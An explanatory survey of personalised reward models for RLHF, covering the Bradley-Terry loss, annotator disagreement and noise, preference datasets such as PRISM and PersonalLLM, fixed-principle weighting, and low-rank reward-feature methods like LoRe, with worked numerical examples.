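# Personalised reward models: learning what an individual user prefers from little feedback

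## What a reward model is, and why one cannot fit every user

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score meant to reflect how much people prefer that response. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgements, either to pick the best of several candidate responses or to train the language model to produce responses that score higher. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped to produce ChatGPT and the chat assistants that followed it.

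Most reward models are shared, meaning they give a response the same score whoever the user is. A personalised reward model's score also depends on the user. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the need with two questions about phones. People mostly agree on which answer is good when the question is which smartphone company is the biggest. When the question is which company makes the best phones, some prefer an answer that names a company, while others prefer one that starts from what the buyer cares about. A shared model that scores either of those answers higher will be wrong for some users.

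### From comparisons to scores

The usual training data are comparisons, in each of which one person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links these choices to scores. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response A to prompt x. Then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

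The logistic function σ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, set out the procedure in this form, and it amounts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, to logistic regression on score differences. Each term is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and grows as the order reverses. Since only differences enter, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

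*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the logistic function from a model of how a single person chooses. Annotator i has a utility $u_i(x,y)$ for each response. When the annotator compares two responses, a random disturbance from a Gumbel distribution shifts each utility, and the annotator picks the response with the higher result. The difference between two independent Gumbel disturbances follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The utility in this derivation belongs to one person, and the subscript i disappears only when developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one function r to them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this step assumes each response has one fixed utility, regardless of who judges it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed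 for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard practice as treating differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

### Ten users and two answers

Suppose ten users each compare a short answer with a long one, over and over. Six always prefer the short answer and four always prefer the long one. Let g be the score gap in favour of the short answer. The average loss of a shared model is

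$$L(g) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(g) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-g)$$

which is smallest where σ(g) = 0.6, so that g = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. As a statement about the group this is perfectly accurate, since the short answer does win 60% of the time.

The shared model's output is a poor prediction of any one user's choice. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the user's chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The shared model gets 60%, with 100% for six users and 0% for the other four. Its average loss is 0.673, hardly better than the 0.693 from giving each response equal probability. Neither more data nor a larger network would help, because the model's only inputs are the prompt and the two responses, which are the same for every user. A model that also took the user's identity as an input could reach 100% accuracy and a loss close to zero.

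Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. Suppose the six users in the example have a gap of 2 in favour of the short answer and the four have a gap of 4 in favour of the long one. The average gap is then (6×2 − 4×4)/10 = −0.4, so the long answer is better on average (if one person's units of reward are comparable with another's, which is debatable). But the six pick the short answer 88% of the time and the four pick it 2% of the time, so it wins 54% of the pooled comparisons and the shared model ranks it first. Ten identical users with a slight preference for the short answer, a gap of 0.14, would produce the same 54%, and for them the short answer is better. Anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish these two populations. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that no method can learn the ranking by average user reward without information about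 who made each comparison. So even a developer who wants one model for everybody has a reason to record who chose what.

### The personalised problem

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, state the task formally. Each user u has an unknown reward function $R_u$. Researchers never observe it, only a set of comparisons $\mathcal{D}_u$ that the user has made. The aim is an estimate

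$$\hat{R}_u = \text{Adapt}(\mathcal{D}_u^{\text{context}};\, \Omega)$$

in which the context set is a handful of the user's comparisons and Ω is whatever all users share, such as model parameters or a prompt template. Pairwise accuracy on the user's remaining comparisons measures success.

The context set often holds only 5 to 15 pairs. A separate reward model fitted to so few would reproduce those choices but fail on the next one. Park and colleagues describe the choice between a shared model and separate ones as a trade-off between bias and variance. A shared model is biased because it averages over people who differ, while a separate model for each user has high variance because it is fitted to so little data. A single comparison is also ambiguous because, as Ryan and colleagues note, it does not show whether the user preferred the response's content or its style.

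If a user's comparisons were in the training data, developers can fit that user's personal parameters along with the rest of the model. A new user supplies at most a few comparisons before the model is used. Papers usually call this person an "unseen user", which can mislead, because under the definition Cai and colleagues use, such a user does provide a few examples at test time. They compute accuracy for each user and then average over users, so that everyone counts equally. Pooling all comparisons can make a shared model look better than it is for many users. If the six short-answer users supplied 100 test comparisons each and the four long-answer users 10 each, the shared model would score 94% on the pool but still only 60% averaged over users.

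### Real disagreement and noise

Personalisation can improve predictions only when users differ from one another in consistent ways. Each of the ten users in the example had a fixed preference. If ten other users each picked the short answer at random 60% of the time, their pooled comparisons would look the same, but knowing which user was choosing would no longer help, and no model could predict the choices with better than 60% accuracy.

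People often change their answer when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want an assistant to use its memory of them, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. When the original preference was slight, they did so 58.6% of the time. If each answer independently matches a person's stable preference with probability q, two answers agree with probability q² + (1−q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. A perfect model of these people's stable preferences would then predict about 80% of their choices. The sample is tiny, so 80% is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that 100% accuracy is the wrong standard for a model of real users.

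Some of the wavering may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, to weak ones partly created by the question's context, to answers they give only because someone asked.

Separating disagreement from carelessness requires some structure in the data, and *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' group membership. Its statistical model handles labels (such as whether a comment is polite) rather than comparisons. It assumes that each item has one true label per group, and that each annotator $j$ gives their group's label with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise answers from a personal habit that doesn't depend on the item. Fitting the model estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. A dissenting label counts as disagreement if others in the annotator's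 group share it, but lowers the annotator's estimated reliability if nobody does.

On synthetic data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG recovered most of the true labels of both groups. Majority voting and four other standard methods missed more of the minority's labels as the groups diverged. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the closest older method. With five labels per item, accuracy was 92% for a minority making up 30% of annotators, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item to match it. On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's judgements of politeness better, but showed no significant difference on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions on offensiveness did not vary systematically by group.

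The method is hard to apply to individuals because it treats everyone in a group as holding the same view, so a taste peculiar to one person would look like noise. For a new user, the evidence has to come from consistent patterns in that user's own choices, and a dozen choices provide little of it. Someone choosing at random would pick the shorter response in at least 11 of 12 comparisons only about 0.3% of the time, but in at least 8 of 12 about 19% of the time. Length is also only one of many patterns that a model might pick out.

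### The datasets that recur

Research on personalised reward models relies on six datasets, two of which come in full and filtered versions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversies, and rate the responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Reddit TLDR contains annotators' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected Community Alignment in five countries. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) simulated the users in *PersonalLLM*. LaMP-QA uses questions people posted on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025) reports its size.

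| Dataset | Users | Number | What each supplies | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, full | Real | 1,500 | Median of 6 conversations, with rated responses | Kirk and colleagues; Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| PRISM, filtered | Real | 720 | Median of 22 comparisons | Ryan and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, full | Real | 13,383 | About 2.5 conversations on average | Ryan and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Real | 131 | Median of 7 comparisons | Ryan and colleagues |
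| Reddit TLDR | Real | 40 after filtering | About 3,750 comparisons | Cai and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Real | 3,603 | Median of 67 comparisons | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 1,000 test users, 10,000 earlier users | 5 comparisons per test user, 50 per earlier user | Zollo and colleagues |
| LaMP-QA | Real | 2,830 questions | Past questions and a rubric, no comparisons | *Pathways of Thoughts* |

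Ryan and colleagues built the benchmark PersonalRewardBench by filtering PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model rated as open to personalisation, and comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed. About 1% of Chatbot Arena users remained, along with 720 PRISM users according to the paper's text, or 723 according to its table of statistics. The filter is designed to remove easy cases, so accuracies on PersonalRewardBench are not comparable with those on the full data. Cai and colleagues use a different subset of PRISM, with 1,287 users.

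PRISM's comparisons also need some care because researchers derive them from ratings. Participants moved a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge adds noise to each person's ratings. Four ratings yield up to six comparisons, so 22 comparisons represent fewer than 22 separate judgements. Data from real users also may not contain a usable individual signal. When Cai and colleagues tested five earlier personalised methods on PRISM, none beat a shared model overall.

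One possible reason is that the responses were too alike. If a grieving user would like a reply that draws on religious faith but every candidate is secular, their choice can't reveal that preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that in 60–80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none expressing traditional values, or none expressing what sociologists call survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. For their Community Alignment dataset, they therefore had one model write several deliberately different responses at once. Some later papers conflate this dataset with their separate survey of 15,000 people.

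PersonalLLM avoids sparse and noisy data by simulating its users. Each user is a random weighting of ten existing reward models and prefers whichever of eight responses has the highest weighted score. The users do disagree with one another, and the most popular response won a majority for only about half of the prompts. But they never contradict themselves, and their comparisons are between a favourite and a least favourite response, so there are no close calls. Their rewards are also weighted sums of a few shared functions, which is exactly the form that several personalised methods assume. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulation faithfully represents human behaviour.

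LaMP-QA contains no preference judgements. Each example has a user's question, the same user's earlier questions, and a rubric listing the points a good answer should address. The dataset's makers extracted these points from the user's own account of what they wanted to know. To test a reward model on LaMP-QA, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to answer the questions and three others to score the answers against the rubrics. No user chose between the answers, so a reward model succeeds on this test by agreeing with the scoring models about how well an answer meets a user's stated needs.

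## What a small fixed set of evaluation principles misses

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to choose a few principles in advance, score every response on each of them, and let users differ only in how much each principle counts. With K principles, the reward for user u is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, s_k(x,y)$$

where $s_k(x,y)$ is the response's score on principle k, which is the same for everyone, and $w_{u,k}$ is the user's weight for that principle. Suppose the principles are helpfulness, factuality and brevity. A thorough answer scores (4, 3, 1) and a quick one scores (3, 3, 4). A user with weights (1, 1, 0) gives the thorough answer 7 and the quick one 6, while a user with weights (1, 1, 1) gives them 8 and 10 and so prefers the quick one. A new user supplies only K numbers, either by setting them directly or by making a few comparisons from which the developer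 estimates them.

The scores can come from a model trained on attribute ratings. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained a reward model to predict all five ratings. To train language models, they combined three of the predictions into one score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose these weights, which are the same for every user, because they best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark. Replacing them with each user's own weights, perhaps including a negative one for verbosity, would make this a personalised reward model.

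*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes an early personalised system of this kind. It uses three dimensions, each with two opposed preferences: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or full answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. These combine to give eight kinds of user. GPT-4, in place of human annotators, compared responses on one preference at a time. Jang and colleagues then trained a separate language model for each preference and, for a given user, averaged the parameters of the three models that matched. Ten such dimensions would require 20 models, whereas a method that trains a single model on all the combinations would have to cover 1,024 of them. The two methods performed about equally well. Their average win rates against all the other methods tested were 55.2% for the merged models and 52.5% for the single model with GPT-4 as judge,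 and 55.3% and 58.7% with 24 crowdworkers as judges.

This experiment could not show how well the three dimensions describe real people, because every simulated user wanted exactly one of the eight available combinations. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have preferences outside the predefined ones. When they added sassy and sarcastic styles, they had to train another model for each.

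### Criteria outside the set

Suppose a user prefers answers to moral questions that present several viewpoints. Two answers both score (4, 3, 2) on helpfulness, factuality and brevity, but only one presents several viewpoints. A reward model that weights only these three scores gives both answers the same reward whatever the weights, so it can only guess which one the user prefers. If 40% of the user's comparisons are like this and the model predicts all the others correctly, its accuracy is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, and more comparisons from this user will not raise it.

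The missing criterion can also distort the other weights. If the answers with several viewpoints were also longer in the user's first few comparisons, the fitted weight on brevity will be negative. The model will then score a long, one-sided answer higher than a short, balanced one.

Some evidence suggests that people care about more than a standard list contains. In the PRISM survey, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 participants how important seven attributes were to them (values, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity, creativity and helpfulness). They also included a free-text box for anything else, which 332 participants used. In the P-GenRM paper, Zhang and colleagues let a language model name its own criteria for PRISM users, and these included some outside the seven, such as nuance, structure and philosophical engagement. Neither result shows that these additional criteria decided anyone's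 choices.

### Weights that change with the situation

Even a principle on the list may have no single correct weight for a user. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants brief replies while driving and expressive ones at leisure. Suppose this user's weight on brevity is +1 in the car and −1 at home, and one response scores 1 point higher on brevity than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user picks the briefer response 73% of the time in the car and 27% of the time at home. If half of the comparisons come from each setting, the user picks the briefer response 50% of the time overall, and the best-fitting single weight is 0. A model with that weight predicts 50% in both settings, although the user's choices are fairly predictable in each.

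If all the user's comparisons came from the car, the outcome would be worse. The fitted weight on brevity would be +1, and the model would be right only 27% of the time at home. Adding more principles would not help unless they captured the setting, because the weight on brevity has to differ between the car and home.

It is harder to say how often this happens with real users. PRISM participants rated the importance of each attribute once in the survey, and after each conversation they rated how much it had mattered to their choice of response. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Weights that change with the situation would produce this result, but Kirk and colleagues point out that the particular models or the task design could also have produced it.

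Zhang and colleagues also show the weights, out of 100, that a language model inferred for one PRISM user on two topics. For a music recommendation, it gave creativity and diversity 10 points each. For a question about moral responsibility, it dropped both and gave philosophical engagement 15 points. The shift is plausible, but the user never confirmed it, and the weights are inconsistent with the model's reasoning. That reasoning cited the user's own rating for "values" rising to 30 on ethical topics, yet the model gave "values" 5 points for the moral question and 10 for music.

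### Principles that overlap

If two principles always receive the same score s, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all produce a reward of 2s, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Real attributes can come close to this. In the *HelpSteer2* ratings, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, although verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness, at 0.06.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap among eleven named concepts, including helpfulness, factuality, safety, values and creativity. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses meant to differ only in that concept. A reward model converted each response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept's direction is the average difference between the two embeddings in a pair. If the eleven directions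 were perpendicular, users could differ in eleven independent ways.

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a set really contains. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes and how much of the set's spread lies along each. If $p_i$ is the share on axis i, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 11 when eleven axes have equal shares of the spread, and 1 when one axis has all of it. If two axes have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.38, because the second adds little.

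The eleven concepts had an effective rank of only 3.48. Five of them, which concern general quality, had an effective rank of 1.54. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 would mean they were identical. If a user wants a weight of +1 on safety and −1 on values, and each direction has length 1, the combination has length √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. The two principles almost cancel, so the user's reward hardly changes from one response to another.

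These figures depend on one reward model and on the language model that wrote the examples. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples for six of the concepts, the two resulting directions for each concept had an average cosine of 0.667, and the cosine for repetition was negative. People may well distinguish safety from values much better than this reward model does. But if a developer used its embeddings to score the eleven concepts and gave users a slider for each, users would have closer to three or four independent controls.

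### How much a user's own weights add

Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary test of what a judge needs to know about a user. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, different kinds of information about PRISM users and asked it to score the responses. They used a 15% sample of the data and averaged the accuracies over five runs.

| Information given to the judge | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
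| User's description of their own values | 63.22% |
| Demographics | 63.34% |
| User's attribute weights | 63.63% |
| Persona inferred by the judge | 64.02% |
| User's stated style requirements | 64.24% |
| Persona, style requirements and weights together | 66.17% |

Attribute weights, the information a fixed-principle model relies on, improved accuracy by 1.21 points. Style requirements in the user's own words added 1.82 points, and the weights, style requirements and user's past choices together added 3.75. So the weights were useful, but they left out something that the user's own words or past choices supplied.

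The differences are too small to rank the individual kinds of information. Averaging five runs reduces the randomness in o3's answers but not the error from a small sample. With 2,000 comparisons, for example, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because o3 scored only 56.34% in the paper's main PRISM test without Zhang and colleagues' prompt for inferring a persona and criteria.

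The weights may have been uninformative. They are PRISM's "choice attributes", which participants rated after a conversation to explain a choice they had already made, and Kirk and colleagues report that these ratings bunch towards the top of the scale. If a user rates almost everything near 100, it is hard to tell from the weights which attributes that user would give up for others. The test also did not restrict o3 to the listed attributes, so it measures how much the weights add to a judge's existing knowledge, not how accurate a model would be with only the weighted attributes.

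### The case for a fixed set

One advantage of a fixed set is that users can read and change their own weights, and there is evidence that people like this kind of control. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and asked how acceptable they found several ways of personalising a model. Methods that ask for preferences or ratings averaged 74.2 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. When participants saw the instructions for an AI that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. These results support asking users what they want, but not sliders in particular, because the instructions were free text and the well-liked methods included rating responses. Slider settings also don't always show which attributes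 a user prioritises. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 33 of 1,396 PRISM participants gave all seven attributes the same importance.

Named principles also make a system easier to audit. A developer can look for users with a negative weight on factuality, or forbid negative weights on safety. Overlap between principles weakens this safeguard. The directions for values and safety have a cosine of 0.98, so a low enough weight on values will cancel the effect of the safety weight, even if that weight never changes.

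Fixed sets need little data from each user, and the scoring model can be trained on little data too. *HelpSteer2* contains only about 10,000 pairs of responses, roughly a tenth as many as earlier datasets, and a reward model trained on it came top of a leading benchmark in June 2024. Some of this efficiency came from removing disagreement. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations, including some from people who often disagreed with others, though *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that differences between annotators can reflect individual preferences. Even after this filtering, agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. The weighted sum assumes that everyone would score a response the same way on each principle, which is doubtful for verbosity and complexity, where tastes seem especially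 likely to differ.

### Learned features and written rubrics

A developer can learn a set of scoring functions from many users' comparisons rather than name the principles, then fit weights on those functions for each user. The learned functions can capture patterns that nobody thought to list, and two functions have been enough on current datasets.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, compared learned scoring functions with ones based on attribute ratings. Their reward model mixes 20 learned functions, and a small network weights each according to the prompt. They adjusted only this network, using 50 comparisons for each of seven target preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%. ArmoRM, a larger model whose scoring functions come from attribute ratings, gained 0.63 points and reached 42.87%.

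The gap probably overstates the weakness of fixed attributes. ArmoRM's accuracy did not change on five of the seven preferences, which suggests that the procedure barely changed its weights. The targets were also single named attributes rather than people. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, the learned functions gained only 2.47 points.

Learned features are harder to interpret. With ordinary training, the functions behaved almost identically, and the large gain required extra penalties that made them differ. On a dataset of Reddit answers, those penalties made the functions much easier to match to topics but lowered overall accuracy from 72.88% to 70.18%. Even then, Wang and colleagues described when a function applies, for example when someone "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", but not what kind of answer it rewards, so a user could hardly set a weight on it.

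A language model can write a new rubric for each user and situation, which keeps the criteria in plain language without fixing them in advance. This could handle both the driver who wants brevity and the user who wants several viewpoints. Zhang and colleagues list as limitations that the model has to write out an assessment before it can give a score and that it needs three past choices from each user. The user also doesn't set the criteria or weights, so a readable rubric can still be wrong about what that person wants.

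## Learning shared reward features and a set of weights for each user

The idea of learning a few scoring functions from many users comes from recommender systems. A film service can arrange its ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because nobody has seen most of the films. To fill them in, the service assumes that tastes vary in only a few ways. It gives each user K numbers and each film K numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. In matrix form,

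$$P \approx WR$$

where P is the table, W has a row of K numbers for each user and R has a column of K numbers for each film. With 10,000 users, 1,000 films and K = 8, the table has 10 million cells but W and R contain only 88,000 numbers, so a small fraction of the cells can be enough to estimate them. This technique, low-rank factorisation, also works with comparisons, since the difference between two cells in a user's row can serve as the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula.

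A language model's responses do not fit in such a table, because each item is a prompt paired with a response and almost every pair is new. R would need a column for every possible text. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the columns with a function that computes K numbers from any prompt and response.

### How LoRe computes a reward

An existing reward model, whose parameters stay frozen, converts the prompt and response into an embedding $e(x,y)$ of 4,096 numbers. A learned matrix V with K rows converts the embedding into K reward features. The user's reward is the weighted sum of those features:

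$$\phi(x,y) = V e(x,y), \qquad r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top \phi(x,y)$$

This has the same form as the weighted sum of named principles, except that training finds V and everyone's weights from the comparisons alone.

Suppose training has produced two features that happen to track brevity and warmth. Response A has features (2, −1) and response B has (−1, 2). For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), A scores 1.4 and B scores −0.4. The gap of 1.8 gives an 86% chance that this user chooses A. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the gap is −1.8 and the chance is 14%.

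LoRe learns the matrix and the user weights together by minimising

$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_u|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in \mathcal{D}_u} -\log \sigma\Big(w_u^\top\big(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big)$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, computed with each user's own weights. Dividing by $|\mathcal{D}_u|$, the number of comparisons from user u, makes every user count equally. Each comparison changes a feature in proportion to the user's weight on it, so a user who cares mostly about brevity has little effect on the warmth feature. Users with similar tastes also jointly shape the features they rely on.

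With K = 8, the matrix has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers and each user adds 8. A thousand users therefore need 40,768 numbers in total, compared with about 4.1 million if each had a separate linear reward model. For a new user, LoRe keeps V fixed and fits only the 8 weights with a small logistic regression.

The matrix can only pick out patterns that are linear in the frozen embedding. Bose and colleagues suggest two more flexible versions. One replaces the matrix with a small neural network, and the other also adjusts the model's earlier layers, which are otherwise frozen. More flexible versions can also memorise the training data more easily. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on Community Alignment, it predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons correctly but only 61% of the held-out ones. With a single feature, it did not overfit in this way and nearly matched the reward model it started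 from.

### Should weights be allowed to be negative?

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The difference between a user's scores for two responses is then a weighted average of the differences on each feature. If every feature scores response A above response B, no weights can represent a user who prefers B. With only one feature, the weight must be 1, so every user has the same reward function.

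*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model from Google DeepMind that allows both positive and negative weights. With a single brevity feature, a user who likes short answers could have a weight of +1 and a user who likes long ones a weight of −1. A model with only non-negative weights can represent both preferences by using two features, one for brevity and one for length. Eldagla and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate on simulated users.

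K + 1 features with non-negative weights can rank responses in every way that K features with signed weights can. With features for brevity and warmth, for example, adding one feature that penalises both removes the need for negative weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe LoRe's restriction as slight, but this is true only if training finds features that oppose one another, which LoRe's loss does not directly require.

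The restriction has two advantages. Weights that sum to one are easy to read as shares, and a few misleading comparisons cannot reverse a new user's reward, as they can with signed weights. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a one-feature model with signed weights to 200 Community Alignment users five times, and the fitted weight reversed the shared ranking in 13 of the 1,000 cases. Hardly anyone in that dataset appeared to want the opposite of what most people wanted, although a single feature is a crude test.

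### Why a learned feature has no fixed meaning

If weights can take either sign, many different sets of features produce exactly the same rewards. In the example above, replace brevity b and warmth h with their sum s = b + h and their difference d = b − h. The first user's reward becomes

$$0.8b + 0.2h = 0.5s + 0.3d$$

and the second user's becomes 0.5s − 0.3d. Response A now has features (1, 3) and response B has (1, −3), and the gaps are still 1.8 and −1.8. No comparison could show whether the true features are brevity and warmth or their sum and difference.

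The same holds for any invertible K × K matrix R. Changing the features to $R\phi$ and the weights to $(R^{-1})^\top w_u$ leaves every reward unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a developer could use such a change to give one feature any desired similarity to a named concept without altering any predictions. The data can determine only each user's complete reward function and the set of reward functions that some choice of weights can produce. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only complete reward functions, or axes calculated from how users' rewards differ.

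Non-negative weights rule out the sum-and-difference version, because the second user needs a weight of −0.3, but they do not make the features unique. If these two users were the only ones in training, the features could equally be f₁ = 0.8b + 0.2h and f₂ = 0.2b + 0.8h, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under LoRe's restriction, two sets of features that fit the training users equally well can differ in which new users they can represent. Someone who cares only about brevity has weights (1, 0) on the original features but would need (4/3, −1/3) on f₁ and f₂, which LoRe does not allow.

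### LoRe's reported gains and a later refit

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a shared reward model that used the same frozen embeddings. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, later repeated the comparison with a smaller language model, training all its parameters. The table gives pairwise accuracy for new users. The Reddit TLDR rows differ in how many comparisons each training user supplied.

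| Dataset | Shared model, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared model, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 93.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 92.5% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons | 60.0% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
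| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |

The 10-point gain on PRISM disappeared in the refit, and Eldagla and colleagues report that a fault in LoRe's released preprocessing affected the published accuracies. The gain would have been remarkable, since PRISM's new users supplied fewer than four examples each on average. More surprisingly, LoRe did worse than the shared model on PersonalLLM in the refit, even though the simulated users' rewards there have exactly the form that LoRe assumes.

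The factorisation evidently works well only if training finds good features and weights. Lee and colleagues also tested PReF, another version of it. On the most diverse PersonalLLM users, PReF reached 94.4% for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, well below the shared model's 90.5%.

### More people or more comparisons from each?

A developer with a budget for 6,000 comparisons could collect 100 from each of 60 people or one from each of 6,000. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice by asking how far a model's average loss on the collected data can be from its average loss over the whole population. Let m be the number of people and n the number of comparisons from each. After rescaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the difference is at most

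$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta)$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance, across people, of each person's average loss. Collecting more comparisons from the same people shrinks only the first term, so reducing the second requires more people.

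For example, if the within-person variance is 0.04, the between-person variance is 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.062 with 60 people and 100 comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from those 60 people would lower it only to 0.061. Spreading the original 6,000 comparisons over 600 people lowers it to 0.015, and over 6,000 people to 0.008.

Taken literally, the formula implies collecting one comparison per person, but this does not carry over directly to learning reward features. One comparison gives almost no information about a person's eight weights, and without reasonable weights it is hard to tell which features to adjust in response to that person's choice. Barreto and colleagues extend the analysis to new users by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model, which then takes additional comparisons from each person to fit them. So the formula supports recruiting more people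 once each has supplied enough comparisons to estimate their weights, but it does not specify how many are enough.

A second result applies to the model that training selects, rather than one fixed in advance. The possible excess loss grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected. Training can select from more personalised models than shared ones, so a personalised model may need more data. The extra data is worth collecting only if people disagree.

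### Reward features on simulated users

To test their model, Barreto and colleagues replaced the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with several reward features and trained the whole network. They simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of vowels or its use of synonyms for words in the prompt. In the standard setting, 60 of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users supplied the training comparisons, and each property had a 70% chance of being liked. Without being given the 13 properties, the model learned 32 features from the comparisons. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new users.

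| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy with 32 reward features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, personalisation made predictions worse than those of a shared reward model, which scored 62.6%. It began to help somewhere between five and ten comparisons. Some difficulty is unavoidable, because many different combinations of 13 tastes can explain a few choices. But a model that does worse than the shared one would improve if it kept a new user's weights close to the average until it had more evidence.

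Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting a new final layer for each user on top of the shared model. This reached only 62.9% with ten comparisons, and they conclude that features learned without regard to who chose what cannot capture the differences between users. The test is not entirely fair, because the shared model's final layer has 1,024 weights per user rather than 32, and ten comparisons are very few for fitting that many.

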